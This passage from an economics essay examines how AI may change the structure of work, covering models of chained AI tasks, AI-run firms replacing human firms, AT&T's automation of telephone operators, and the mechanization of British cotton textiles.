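The skill rule gives employers another reason to automate an expert task inside a chain. A chain requires only the skill to check its last output, so an employer who automates the expert task stops paying for the expert's skill in every hour of the job. An employer can also respond by splitting the expert task off. *The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2025), an earlier draft, uses the term "tent-pole tasks" for a long low-skill task next to a short high-skill one. This contrast has historically been a reason to divide labor, since otherwise a highly skilled person spends most of the day on simple work. If AI shortens the simple work, this reason weakens and the two tasks may go back into one job.

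### How far the assumptions hold

For convenience, the chain formula assumes that AI's errors in different tasks are independent, the person can retry without limit, AI itself is free, and the final check catches every error.

Assuming that tasks succeed or fail independently probably overstates the cost of chains within a single run. If one misunderstanding causes errors in several tasks, runs tend to succeed or fail as a whole. In the extreme, two tasks with success rates of 0.7 would always succeed or fail together, and their chain would succeed 70 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent if they were independent.

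Errors that repeat from one run to the next have the opposite effect, and they seem the more serious problem. The formula assumes that a success rate of 0.3 on the exclusions means AI gets any dataset right on 30 percent of attempts. But AI might instead handle 30 percent of datasets and fail on the others every time, which would make a second attempt useless. If the person then runs the three-task chain once and goes back to the old arrangement whenever it fails, the expected time is about 30 minutes. That is still less than 35.4, but the saving shrinks from 20 minutes to 5. Real work is probably somewhere in between, since a person can tell the AI system what went wrong and so improve the next attempt. Retries also require that a failed run do no harm, which is true of a draft chart but not of a payment or an email to a customer.

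The assumption that AI costs nothing fits a flat subscription, and Demirer and colleagues argue that charging for each use wouldn't change the model's logic. The example supports them. If the worker costs $60 an hour, raising the price of AI leads to more checking before it leads the worker to take over the exclusions. Once each attempt at a task costs more than roughly 30 cents, it saves money to check the exclusions before AI starts the chart, so that a failure doesn't waste AI work on the chart. AI keeps doing the exclusions until each attempt costs about $2.70. Nicole Immorlica, who helped develop the chain model, and Inbal Talgam-Cohen write in *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) that AI is currently expensive at scale, and they mention a student who accidentally used up a whole course's budget.

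Reliability can also be expensive. A chain of ten tasks that each succeed 95 percent of the time succeeds only 60 percent of the time, and raising that to 90 percent takes a success rate of almost 99 percent on each task. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) finds that the last gains in accuracy cost disproportionately more than earlier ones. It is therefore often cheapest to have AI do part of a task and a person do the rest. Using data on computer vision, the paper estimates that a firm developing its own AI systems would find it worthwhile to automate work accounting for only about 11 percent of the pay for tasks exposed to that technology.

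This is weaker evidence against chains than it may seem. Li and colleagues also find that when many firms share one AI service and its development cost, AI typically does most of any task it is used for. Employers who rent a general-purpose model are closer to that situation. Li and colleagues' model also treats each task separately, so it leaves out the interruption when a person has to resolve the remaining uncertainty in the middle of a workflow.

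The assumption about the final check matters most. A chart drawn from badly chosen records can look good, and a person who sees only the chart may not notice the problem. Suppose the person catches nine errors out of ten. About 26 percent of the three-task runs are correct, so 74 of every 100 runs are bad, and about 7 of those get through. More than a fifth of the charts that the person accepts are then wrong. The expected time falls from 15.6 minutes to 12.1 because the person rejects fewer charts, so an employer who measures only time would see an improvement.

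This problem nearly disappears when AI is highly reliable. If all three tasks had success rates of 0.99, the same imperfect check would let through about 3 bad charts in 1,000. Missed errors are most dangerous in the case that produces the model's most surprising result, when AI takes over a task it often gets wrong.

There is some evidence that people check poorly. Autor's slides reproduce results from a 2023 experiment by Noy and Zhang in which 453 professionals did writing tasks, some of them with ChatGPT. A third of the participants with access submitted its first output unedited. Those who said they had edited were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in the text, and longer editing was not associated with better grades. AI models are much better now, and the experiment measured editing rather than the detection of known errors, but the economic model depends on reliable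 checking, and these results don't suggest that people check reliably. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen also note that people who delegate code to a large team of AI agents don't plan to review it line by line.

Checking a longer chain thoroughly would presumably take more time, which Demirer and colleagues leave out for simplicity. In their three-task example, checking the final chart could take 9 minutes instead of 4 before the chain lost its advantage over giving each task to the person or the AI, whichever does it better alone. But most of that 5-minute margin exists because the chain avoids a long data check, and few tasks take as long to check as to do.

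### Freed time against shared checking

The two mechanisms change the standard that AI has to meet in opposite directions. In the earlier illustration of Gans and Goldfarb's model, the quality a machine needed rose from about 0.15 for the first task to 1 for the last, because the person had more time for whatever remained. In the chain example, AI needs a success rate of 0.58 to take the exclusions if it cannot chain them with anything, about 0.43 if it can chain them with the chart, and 0.12 if they are in the middle of the run, between the cleaning and the chart. Quality and success rate are different quantities, so only the directions are comparable. A rate as low as 0.12 would make sense only if people could retry without limit.

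The models disagree because they treat the person's freed time differently. Demirer and colleagues assume that each task takes a fixed time by hand and that the person does it correctly. When AI takes over the neighboring tasks, the person spends less time working but doesn't do the exclusions any better. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, the person puts all the freed time into the remaining tasks and does them better. The result that better AI on neighboring tasks never returns a task to people depends on ruling out this improvement. If the person got better at the exclusions as AI took over the cleaning, the employer might have reason to give the exclusions back to them.

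Keeping the person on the exclusions takes about 20 more minutes per chart than having AI run all the steps as one chain. An employer gains from this if the person's extra attention adds more to the value of the analysis than 20 minutes of pay. It easily could when the chart informs a decision about a new factory, but it probably would not for a weekly sales chart. Demand also matters, because the person needs something valuable to do with the freed time.

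A human task at the beginning or end of a run interrupts AI's work less than one in the middle. This favors the data scientist who defines the question and presents the findings, because AI can do everything in between in a single run. Interrupting the work also takes less effort at a natural stopping point, such as a finished design or a signed-off specification, because the next person can quickly understand and check what has been done. In Demirer and colleagues' account, hand-offs similarly take more effort when the receiver has to reconstruct what somebody else was thinking.

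Chains also need a known order of tasks, so unpredictable demand makes them harder to form, at least until AI can handle the difficult cases. Garicano counts such demand among the things that hold a job together. The chain model doesn't cover tasks that the law reserves for a person, because those stay with the person however reliably AI could do them.

When a human judgment falls in the middle of otherwise automated work, the employer can keep it there, give it to AI, or move it. In the example, the cheapest arrangement had the person settle the exclusions before the run began. A data scientist could do this by writing rules for which records to leave out, and a senior lawyer could do it by setting criteria before AI reviews the documents. The person still decides, but in general terms and before seeing the particular cases. Whether that is as good as judging them one by one depends on how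 often the cases contain something the rules did not anticipate.

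## Models in which firms run by AI replace firms run by people

In the models of freed time and AI chains, an employer decides what to do with each task of an existing job. A data scientist can also lose work without any such decision. A new company might sell market analysis that AI agents carry out from the first question to the final presentation, and the data scientist's clients will switch if the price is low enough. A strong bundle protects a job by making it expensive to split, but it does not protect the data scientist here because nobody has to split the job.

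In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), all of Google DeepMind, model how firms run by AI could replace firms run by people. In their model, people and AI agents sort themselves into firms that compete to sell the same product. The supply of people is fixed, but a firm can run as many copies of an AI agent as it likes if it pays for the computing. A firm survives only if no other combination of people and AI could profitably undercut it.

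### Competence and coordination

In the model, each person and each AI agent has two kinds of capability. Competence is skill at the tasks, and it raises a firm's output by the same proportion at any size. Coordination capability is skill at working with others, and it determines how output per worker changes as the firm grows.

The paper's numerical example has two tasks, coding and writing. A firm's competence L is the harmonic mean of its average scores in the two, a kind of average that stays close to the lower number. As in Kremer's function, weakness in one task therefore holds back the whole product. Working alone, a coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of such coders and of writers with the reverse scores averages 5 on each task, so its competence is 5.

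In a firm of m workers, output per worker is

L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

where c is the average coordination capability. The middle factor is the gain from dividing the work more finely, which rises quickly and then levels off. The last factor is the cost of having more colleagues to keep up with, and while c is below 1 it gets worse with every hire. Output per worker therefore peaks at a best size of 1.75/(1 − c) − 1. That is 6 workers when c is 0.75, about 17 when it is 0.9, and 174 when it is 0.99. From 1 upward there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker. Competence doesn't appear in the formula for best size, so making the members better at their tasks gives the firm no reason to grow.

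### Coders, writers and coordinators

The example economy has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. The coders and writers are specialists, each with a coordination capability of 0.75. The coordinators score 1 on both tasks and 0.97 on coordination. Anyone can earn 0.25 outside these firms (the outside option), and a unit of output sells for 0.30.

The coordinators are the least skilled workers in the economy at individual tasks, and one working alone would earn 0.70. Without them, the specialists form two firms of six and produce 165.3 units in total. Adding a coordinator to each firm raises the total to 182. The additional 16.7 units sell for about 5.0, or 2.5 per coordinator. In equilibrium, coordinators earn 2.41 and specialists earn 4.15. Output per head falls from 13.8 to 13.0 when the coordinators join, so an employer who looked only at that average would not hire them.

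Imas and colleagues then add AI agents, which cost 1 per copy, and vary what the agents are good at. The product sells in a large market that can absorb any amount and in a small one that cannot.

| AI capability | Specialists | Coordinators | AI firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | All work, pay 4.15 | All work, pay 2.41 | None |
| Average human level at tasks and coordination | All work, pay 2.90 | All work, pay 1.30 | About seven copies each |
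| Better than everyone at tasks, coordination unchanged | Work in human teams, pay 0.39 | Work with AI copies, pay 0.48 | Still about seven copies each |
| Coordination above 1, tasks no better than the best people | All work | Some lose their jobs | One giant firm in the large market |
| Better than everyone at tasks, and coordination above 1 | Keep jobs in the small market | Lose their jobs | One giant firm in the large market |

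AI of average ability lowers everyone's pay, though no one loses their job. Human teams remain far more productive than AI firms because they combine people with opposite strengths. But specialists earned part of their pay because they were scarce. Once firms can copy an AI agent at will, the price of the product falls by about a third, to what it costs AI firms to make it.

When AI gains only competence, coordinators come to earn more than specialists, because one good coordinator raises the output of very productive AI copies. Coordinators still earn 80 percent less than before AI, but the product is also much cheaper, so their pay buys more of it than that figure suggests.

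Better coordination has the opposite effect on them. A human coordinator adds little to AI copies that work together better than people do, while specialists can still be worth their wages in the small market. Once AI coordination passes 1, a firm always gains by growing. At 1.02, for example, a firm a thousand times larger gets about 15 percent more from each copy, so it can undercut every smaller rival if the market is large enough to buy its output.

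Because of comparative advantage, specialists keep some work even when AI is better at everything, as long as they are cheap enough. Imas and colleagues say this describes AI only just past the threshold, and they do not work out what happens as AI improves further.

### Gradual and sudden displacement

The paper follows employment over time by raising the outside option to 1, the cost of an AI copy, and improving AI in small steps.

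In one run, AI coordination stays at 0.96 while AI skill at both tasks rises from 3 to 3.4. A firm that mixes people and AI copies serves the small market and starts with 4.58 specialists (the model allows fractions). It gradually replaces them, and none remain once AI skill reaches about 3.30. The specialists earn exactly their outside option throughout, so they could not tell from their pay that they were about to be replaced.

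In the other run, AI skill stays at 4 and AI coordination rises from 0.80. All twelve specialists work in firms without AI until coordination reaches about 0.85, when they all lose their jobs at once.

Under the output formula, a small improvement in coordination is enough to make the AI firm the cheaper producer. A team of six specialists produces 13.8 units per person. An AI firm produces 12.2 units per copy when its coordination is 0.80 and 13.7 when it is 0.85, about 12 percent more. Since a person now costs at least as much as a copy, the AI firm becomes cheaper at a coordination of about 0.85. It is still less competent than the human team (4 against 5), but it can use about eleven copies productively, while the human team has to stop at six people.

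In this case, falling pay would give some warning of the job losses. If firms break even, the specialists' pay falls from about 1.13 at the start of the run to 1 just before their jobs disappear, while employment stays the same. Imas also expects wages in the real economy to be affected before employment or market structure.

Whether AI replaces people gradually or suddenly in an industry depends on which firms have the lowest costs. Firms that mix people and AI have the lowest costs when the two are good at different tasks and coordinate about equally well, and AI then gradually displaces people within those firms. All-human or all-AI firms tend to have the lowest costs when the group that is more productive at the tasks also coordinates better, because adding members of the other group lowers both competence and the gains from size. Replacement is then sudden. Better AI coordination can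 move an industry from the first situation to the second, so gradual job losses could come before sudden ones.

People can also stay in a firm for their coordination alone. In a version of the model that assigns workers to tasks in the standard way, people disappear only when

best relative productivity + (human − AI coordination) × ln(1 + m) ≤ outside option / cost of an AI copy

where m is the best size of an AI-only firm. In the paper's example, AI is twice as productive as people at every task, so the first term is 0.5. Human coordination is 0.95 and the right-hand side is 0.6. When AI coordination is 0.80, the left side comes to about 0.64 and people keep working. It drops to 0.6 when AI coordination reaches about 0.88. People therefore leave while they are still better coordinators than AI, because their lead no longer makes up for being half as productive.

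### What the numbers depend on

Imas and colleagues stress that these scenarios follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts, and they call their output formula somewhat ad hoc. The figure of 0.85, for example, assumes an AI skill of 4. Repeating the calculation with a skill of 5 moves the switch to 0.75, the specialists' own level of coordination, and a skill of 3 moves it to about 0.95. With a skill of 2, AI-only firms cannot undercut the human teams until coordination passes 1.

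The general results hold for a wider class of production functions, so the mechanism is more credible than any particular number. But nobody knows how to place a real AI system precisely on the model's coordination scale. Imas and colleagues put present-day AI teams below the threshold of 1 because those teams coordinate poorly. They also list factors that would probably keep one giant firm from taking over a real market, including regulation, competition among AI providers, capacity limits and rigid supply contracts.

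### Limiting tasks in the whole economy

A firm made of AI agents still has to do every task its product requires. Two economy-wide models cover the case in which some of those tasks stay scarce.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI can eventually do all work, given enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. It divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Bottleneck work must expand for the economy to keep growing, and it becomes infinitely valuable if it doesn't. Restrepo's examples include energy production, logistics and science. Supplementary work, which might include live performance or hospitality, can stay fixed without holding growth back.

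In the long run, AI takes over all the bottleneck work, and some supplementary work may stay with people. One would expect nearly the reverse from the O-ring model. Suppose people kept one bottleneck task while computing expanded everything around it. The number of people would fix how much of that task could be done, so its value would rise as the rest of the economy grew. Eventually it would be worth any amount of computing to automate it.

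If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is

Y = A × (Q + human work measured in computing)

where Q is the economy's computing power and A is how much output one unit of it yields. Each person's work counts as the computing needed to replace it, and that sets the wage. People still earn something, because using a computer for their work means not using it elsewhere, but their pay stops growing with the economy. If human work is equivalent to 1 unit of computing, labor's share of income is 50 percent when Q is 1, 10 percent when Q is 9, and 1 percent when Q is 99. Total wages nevertheless end up at least as high as before AI, provided that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources.

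The transition could be smooth or abrupt. If computing is scarce, AI takes over tasks gradually and each group's wages change without jumps. If computing is plentiful but progress is limited by algorithms, employers automate each task as soon as it becomes possible. Workers whose last task is automated this way see their pay drop at once, from a wage raised by their scarcity to the cost of the computing that replaces them.

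In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model tasks as "weak links", meaning that more of one task makes up poorly for a shortage of another. If the economy had an infinite amount of every task but one, total output would still equal the amount of that one. They estimate that if American businesses had automated nothing new after 1950, they would have had 87 percent less productivity growth between 1950 and 2023. Most of the gain came from moving more tasks to machines, which improve faster than people do.

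The weak links then slow growth. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, annual growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, but only after machines have taken over the last weak links. Both dates are uncertain. The March 2026 version is marked preliminary, and Jones and Tonetti identified which tasks had been automated by querying ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call heroic. The projections also use rates from decades when each machine had a narrow use.

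### How fast organizations change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organizations change. Narayanan and Kapoor had made this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that compared AI to electricity and the internet. The obstacles include regulation, professional norms, political resistance and organizational inertia. AI may find new drugs faster, for instance, but clinical trials still take years. In his talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) adds that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he allows that self-improving AI could break with past patterns.

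Kapoor and colleagues disagree with Imas and colleagues less than it might seem. Kapoor and colleagues are writing about how long the replacement takes, while the model by Imas and colleagues predicts only which firms win in the end. That model assumes that a cheaper kind of firm enters the market at once, so the twelve specialists lose their jobs as soon as AI-only production costs less.

New firms have no staff to retrain, no departments to merge and no managers defending an old way of working, so the inertia of existing organizations doesn't slow them directly and may even help them. But regulation, professional norms and customers' habits apply to them too.

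To escape the slow pace, an AI-run firm would therefore need to do every task the product requires adequately and coordinate its agents without human managers. The law would have to let it sell the product without a qualified person taking responsibility for it, and customers would have to be willing to switch and able to judge what they were getting. The firm would need computing capacity, data and suppliers. A company selling simple software online might already come close to meeting these conditions. A drug company could not, because it would have to wait for the same clinical trials as everyone else.

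Many entrants would probably meet most of the conditions and hire people for the rest. Startups built around AI employ about 25 percent fewer people than other startups of the same age, according to research that Imas and colleagues cite, so for now they still rely on people, but on fewer of them. In auditing, where an accountant has to sign, a new firm could hire a few accountants and have AI do nearly everything else. Each accountant would still have the whole protected job, but would sign many more audits than an accountant at an older firm. The older firms could lose their clients, and their accountants could lose their jobs, without those firms ever reorganizing.

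## The telephone operators: ninety years to automate one task

A new firm can design its work around machines from the start, but an established firm has to convert its existing work. AT&T, which provided most US telephone service for much of the twentieth century, took almost ninety years to automate a single task, connecting calls.

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a mechanical switch in 1889, supposedly because the local operator, a competitor's wife, was redirecting his calls. AT&T opened its first dial service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, changed to dial in June 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, divide the delay into two parts. For about thirty years, AT&T had no machine that was good enough and fitted the rest of its business.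 For the next sixty it had one, but it was worth installing only where there were enough telephones.

### Work built around the switchboard

All of a district's telephone lines met at an exchange, where a lamp on the switchboard lit up when a caller was waiting. An operator took the request and usually passed it to a second operator, who rang the other party and completed the connection. At busy times the first operator might handle 200 to 300 calls an hour and the second 800 to 1,000.

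The first operator also timed the call and wrote the ticket for billing. Other operators looked up numbers, set up long-distance calls and dealt with faults on the line. Telephones had no dial because callers only needed to speak, and numbers and directories suited people who gave their requests aloud. Prices also depended on the switchboard, since operators' wages were the main cost that varied with use, and regulators considered costs when approving rates. Feigenbaum and Gross describe connecting calls as an integral task, meaning one that is involved in nearly all of a firm's other activities.

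It was also the bottleneck. A network of N subscribers has N(N − 1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers have more than a billion. In large cities, operators had to learn more exchange names and reach more switchboard positions, and AT&T's need for operators grew faster than its network. By 1920, 65 percent of US telephone workers were operators, most of them young women. In a 1930 internal memo, AT&T warned that at its current growth rate it would soon need most of the young women in American cities as operators.

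Once AT&T had machines, it handed the operators' other duties, timing calls and writing tickets, to other workers without much trouble. Feigenbaum and Gross therefore reject the explanation that the task lasted because it was combined with those duties in one job. In the terms Garicano and colleagues use, the operator's job was a fairly weak bundle. The ties that mattered were between the switchboard and other departments, customers and regulators.

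### What had to change first

For a long time the machine was also not good enough. According to AT&T's own history of its early trials, automatic equipment "did not permit any material savings or better service than manual." It did not match operators on speed and errors until around 1917. AT&T's engineers then recommended it for large cities with several exchanges and expected it to cut the number of operators needed by 70 to 80 percent.

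The telephone number was one remaining obstacle. In a city with several exchanges, a number consisted of the exchange's name and four digits. Callers could say the name to an operator but could not enter it on a dial with ten numbered positions. AT&T printed letters beside the digits so that callers could dial a three-character code for the exchange. Feigenbaum and Gross think dial service might not have been possible without the letters.

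Customers also needed new telephones, numbers and directories, and they had to learn to dial. The telephone companies taught them through newspapers, radio, film previews and demonstrations, and some customers resented having to do the operator's work. The companies rewired the equipment in their exchanges and sometimes put up new buildings. They trained maintenance staff, found other ways to handle emergencies and information requests, and hired operators to work only until the machines started. AT&T's engineers developed semi-mechanical switchboards to link manual and automatic equipment. Costs shifted from wages to equipment, which changed the companies' accounts, and regulators had to approve any price change.

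Preparing an exchange typically took two to three years. The cutover, when workers disconnected the wires from the old switchboard and attached them to the machine, took a few minutes.

Nobody knows how much of the first thirty years' delay was due to these ties and how much to poor machines. A few independent telephone companies used Strowger's system early on, especially in small rural exchanges that could not easily staff a switchboard around the clock. This suggests the machine was usable where less had to be adapted and there was no good manual service to compete with.

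### A model of the integral task

Feigenbaum and Gross model a monopolist whose product requires n activities. Each activity consists of one task of its own plus the integral task, which all the activities share. The firm can do each task by hand or pay a fixed cost to automate it. Automation saves α/2 for each task in an activity. An activity also costs β less if its own task and the integral task use the same technology, whether manual or automatic. Its cost is therefore

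1 − (α/2) × (how many of its two tasks machines do) − β, if the two tasks match

Suppose that α is 0.4 and β is 0.3.

| What the firm automates | Cost per activity | In the example | Tasks to pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − β | 0.7 | 0 |
| Only the integral task | 1 − α/2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Everything except the integral task | 1 − α/2 | 0.8 | n |
| Everything | 1 − α − β | 0.3 | n + 1 |

Automating the integral task alone raises the cost from 0.7 to 0.8, because the firm saves 0.2 on the task and loses 0.3 on the match. The firm would refuse the machine even if it were free. In general, partial automation never lowers the cost when β is greater than α/2. Automating everything cuts the cost to 0.3, so the firm may still want to do that, but it would have to pay to automate all the tasks at once.

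With a β of 0.1, the three costs would be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and the firm could gain immediately by starting with the integral task. The direct saving from automating everything is 0.4 per activity in both cases, because the tasks match before and after automation. Strong interdependence between tasks therefore blocks gradual automation without reducing the direct saving from full automation.

Whether the firm takes the direct route depends on the size of its market. Suppose there are five activities and each one-unit rise in price cuts sales by one unit. If buyers would take 30 units at a price of zero, the firm gains from automating everything as long as each task costs less than about 15 to automate. If they would take 60 units, that limit rises to almost 40. Long periods without automation can therefore end when the market grows, when machines become cheaper or when they save more.

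Feigenbaum and Gross concentrate on a firm that starts with manual work, but their formula also covers a firm where machines already do everything except the integral task. Each activity then costs 0.8, and automating the last task lowers this to 0.3. The firm would gain even if the machine were somewhat worse than the person at that task, because the task would then match the automated work around it. The AI chain model gives a similar result through the cost of checking. The strong tie that kept the task manual when its neighbors were manual favors automating it once they are automated.

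AT&T's history differs from the model in one respect. In the model, a firm that changes its whole system has machines do every task. AT&T redesigned the surrounding work to fit a machine, but people kept doing much of it.

### What happened when a city changed to dial

To measure the changes in the workforce, Feigenbaum and Gross needed to know when each city got its first dial exchange. AT&T had no complete list, so they went through more than 26,000 newspaper pages, because local papers had to tell readers when to start dialing. They combined these dates with census records for 1910 to 1940. Of the 2,992 cities in their sample, 332 got their first dial exchange before the 1940 census.

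The study uses difference-in-differences, comparing the change in a city after its cutover with the change over the same years in cities that had not yet switched. It allows for trends that differ by state and city size. The main estimates use places with at most 100,000 people in 1920, because these usually changed over all at once. Of these places, 261 switched by 1940.

Feigenbaum and Gross report that cutovers reduced the number of operators by nearly half and total employment in the telephone industry by about 30 percent. These are logarithmic estimates, equivalent to ordinary falls of about 36 and 23 percent. Operators still handled long-distance calls, information and emergencies. This work was harder than connecting local calls, and the operators' average age rose by about a year and a half.

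By the same conversion, the number of electrical engineers rose by roughly 14 percent, female clerks by 11 percent, managers by 9 percent and mechanics by 7 percent, while the number of electricians fell by about 10 percent. Feigenbaum and Gross regard the shift from electricians to engineers as the clearest sign that AT&T had to rebuild a system as well as install equipment. The number of workers per manager also fell sharply, mostly because one supervisor had been able to oversee a whole row of operators.

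These gains were small next to the loss of operators, since few people held the growing jobs to begin with. The census records only who worked in the industry, so the evidence for other changes, such as the numbering system and the retraining of customers, comes from company archives and newspapers.

### Why large cities went first

City size explains when cities got dial service better than anything else Feigenbaum and Gross tested. Of the 50 largest cities in 1910, 98 percent had at least some dial service by 1940. The share was 79 percent for the next 50, 31 percent for those ranked 101 to 500, and 7 percent for the rest.

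The reason is that a new subscriber in a network of Q people adds Q possible connections. If each connection costs c to serve by hand, the total cost is about c × Q²/2, and the savings from a machine that lowers c also grow with the square of Q. A city with ten times as many subscribers would save about a hundred times as much. Small towns had to wait until the machines improved or the towns grew, and in 1940 more than 40 percent of Americans still lived in rural areas. The Depression and wartime limits on copper also slowed the work, but only for a few years each.

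Labor shortages seem to have mattered less than you would think from AT&T's records. The records list rising operator wages among the reasons to automate, but cities where more young women had jobs did not switch to dial earlier. Local managers' choices also played a part. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in 1924, and Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, got it in 1939.

We can learn little about interdependence from the last sixty years of the delay. By 1919 AT&T had found ways to fit automatic switching into its business, and it reused them in city after city. The operators on Catalina, an island of about 2,000 people, kept their work until 1978 mainly because so few people lived there.

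### The operators and the women who came after them

Dial service did not immediately reduce the total number of operators. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, count about 135,000 in the telephone industry in 1920, 182,000 in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940. Almost a third of AT&T's telephones had dials by 1930, but the network was growing fast enough to need more operators. By 1940, 60 percent of its telephones had dials, and there were still more operators than in 1920. Over those two decades, the share of operators who were white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 fell from 69 percent to 28 percent.

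Feigenbaum and Gross tracked individual operators from one census to the next, which is difficult because most women changed their names when they married. They used family trees that genealogists had built on the website FamilySearch to link about 27,000 operators to their census records ten years later. They then compared these operators with working women of similar age and background from the same neighborhoods, both in cities that switched to dial and in cities that did not.

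Where service stayed manual, about a quarter of operators still had the same occupation ten years later. A cutover to automatic switching lowered that share by 8 percentage points, or about a third. Few of the displaced women found other jobs in the telephone industry or at private switchboards. Those who were still working were about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

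Cutovers hurt operators over 25 the most. They were the most likely to have made a career of the job, and a cutover made them about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all a decade later. The average effects would probably have been larger in an occupation with less turnover. Up to 40 percent of operators left each year, according to AT&T memos, so many of those who lost their jobs in a cutover would soon have left anyway.

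High turnover also meant that much of the loss fell on women who had not yet been hired. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that automation may have closed off this first job for 10 to 15 percent of the women in the most affected generations. Yet they find no fall in young women's employment rate after cutovers. Among young women who worked, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points. The share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points, and the share in secretarial work rose by 0.5. Those aged 16 to 20 moved mainly into restaurants, which paid less.

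Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross take this as evidence that employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire, as Acemoglu and Restrepo's theory of new tasks predicts. But in cities where the Depression hit hardest, employment fell after cutovers.

The estimated effect on employment is close to zero, but the margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points either way. The lost operator jobs amounted to about 0.7 percent of all young women in the group, so a net loss of that size is just within the margin. The wage data come from a single census and cannot rule out a change of 10 percent in either direction. The growth in secretarial and restaurant work makes a full recovery more plausible but doesn't establish it.

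### What one monopoly can show

AT&T's history, at least for the first thirty years of its delay, supports the prediction that an old system stays entrenched for a long time and then changes as a whole. The case is useful because several common explanations for slow adoption do not apply. AT&T had money, scale and expert managers, knew about automatic switching from early on, and made its own equipment.

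However, this entrenchment differed from the kind in Gans and Goldfarb's model, where the work around the human task is already automated. AT&T's operators kept their task while the surrounding work was still manual, and the rising cost of their work gave the company a reason to replace them. The case is therefore better evidence of how long people can keep a task in a system designed for people than of how long they can keep one when machines do the surrounding work.

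Regulation may help explain the delay, since limits on AT&T's return on capital could have weakened its interest in cutting costs. But the same rules rewarded investment in equipment, because AT&T could use it to justify higher rates, and newspapers often reported rate increases alongside cutovers. Feigenbaum and Gross also note that automation took 64 years in the United Kingdom and 79 in Australia, where state postal services ran the telephones.

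Those services had little competition either, so the comparison can't show whether rivals would have sped up automation. Feigenbaum and Gross suspect they would not have. They cite a study of cement plants in which plants with more competitors were less likely to install efficient kilns, because each had fewer sales to spread the cost over. But that evidence concerns existing firms, and the greater threat might have come from new firms that used automatic switches from the start. Some independent telephone companies did, but AT&T bought many independents and refused to connect others to its network. Its operators may have kept their work longer as a result.

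It is also hard to say how typical the telephone case is. Farmers adopted hybrid corn quickly because it required few other changes, and washing machines replaced laundry work without households having to reorganize. But Feigenbaum and Gross describe how the US Internal Revenue Service in the 1960s had to create a new system for identifying taxpayers and move work from local branches to central offices before computers could process returns. Barcode scanning and factory electrification also required wider changes.

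AI may need fewer such changes than the telephone switch did. Strowger's machine could not understand a spoken exchange name, so AT&T had to change its numbers, its telephones and its customers' habits. An AI system that understands speech could take a caller's request much as an operator did and write the billing ticket too. In the model's terms, β would be small, and employers could automate one task at a time. New prices, legal responsibility and customers' acceptance could still hold them back. The small towns' long wait seems less likely to recur, because an employer can rent an AI system instead of installing a machine in every exchange, although it still has to pay to fit the system into its work.

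## Other automation waves: textiles, electric power, banks and factories

Unlike AT&T, the British cotton industry could mechanize one task at a time, because weavers received yarn as a finished product. A weaver could use machine-spun yarn on an existing loom. The weak interdependence of spinning and weaving helps explain why cotton is the clearest historical case of a cascade.

### Cotton: each machine made the next one worth inventing

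Spinning turns raw cotton into yarn, and weaving turns yarn into cloth. John Kay's flying shuttle sped up weaving in the 1730s, and spinners could not keep up. Inventors then mechanized spinning, so weavers fell behind, and eventually the power loom replaced them. Rosenberg (1969), in *The Direction of Technological Change*, called this kind of chain a "compulsive sequence."

Rosenberg asked why firms mechanize one task before another. He argued that they cannot look everywhere for improvements, so they work on whatever is most obviously holding up the rest. In the early 1890s, for example, bicycle makers got a tool that shaped the outside of a wheel hub faster than their drills could bore the inside, and they soon adopted a better drill. The wish to save money can't explain which task firms mechanize first, because they want to cut every cost. Some economists had even argued that high wages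 give firms no special reason to save labor, since a pound saved on wages is worth the same as a pound saved on materials.

Spinning machines quickly removed one constraint on cotton production. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, 2,000 hours with Samuel Crompton's spinning mule in 1780, and about 300 with the power-assisted mules of 1795, according to Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024).

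Cheap yarn then made weavers scarce. In the best years, between about 1780 and 1800, a handloom weaver reportedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week. Many former spinners took up weaving, and the number of handloom weavers rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 240,000 in 1820. In 1806 weavers still earned 20 shillings a week, about twice the pay of a cotton factory worker.

An observer in 1800 would have called this entrenchment. As late as 1819, the economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind.

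By then handloom weavers' pay had fallen to 99 pence a week, less than factory workers earned. Britain had 2,400 power looms in 1813, 14,150 in 1820 and at least 100,000 in 1833. By the mid-1820s, one boy minding two power looms could weave up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home. Britain still had 200,000 to 250,000 handloom weavers in the early 1830s, mostly because they had few other ways to earn a living. Counting weavers alone would have shown no loss for more than a decade after their pay collapsed.

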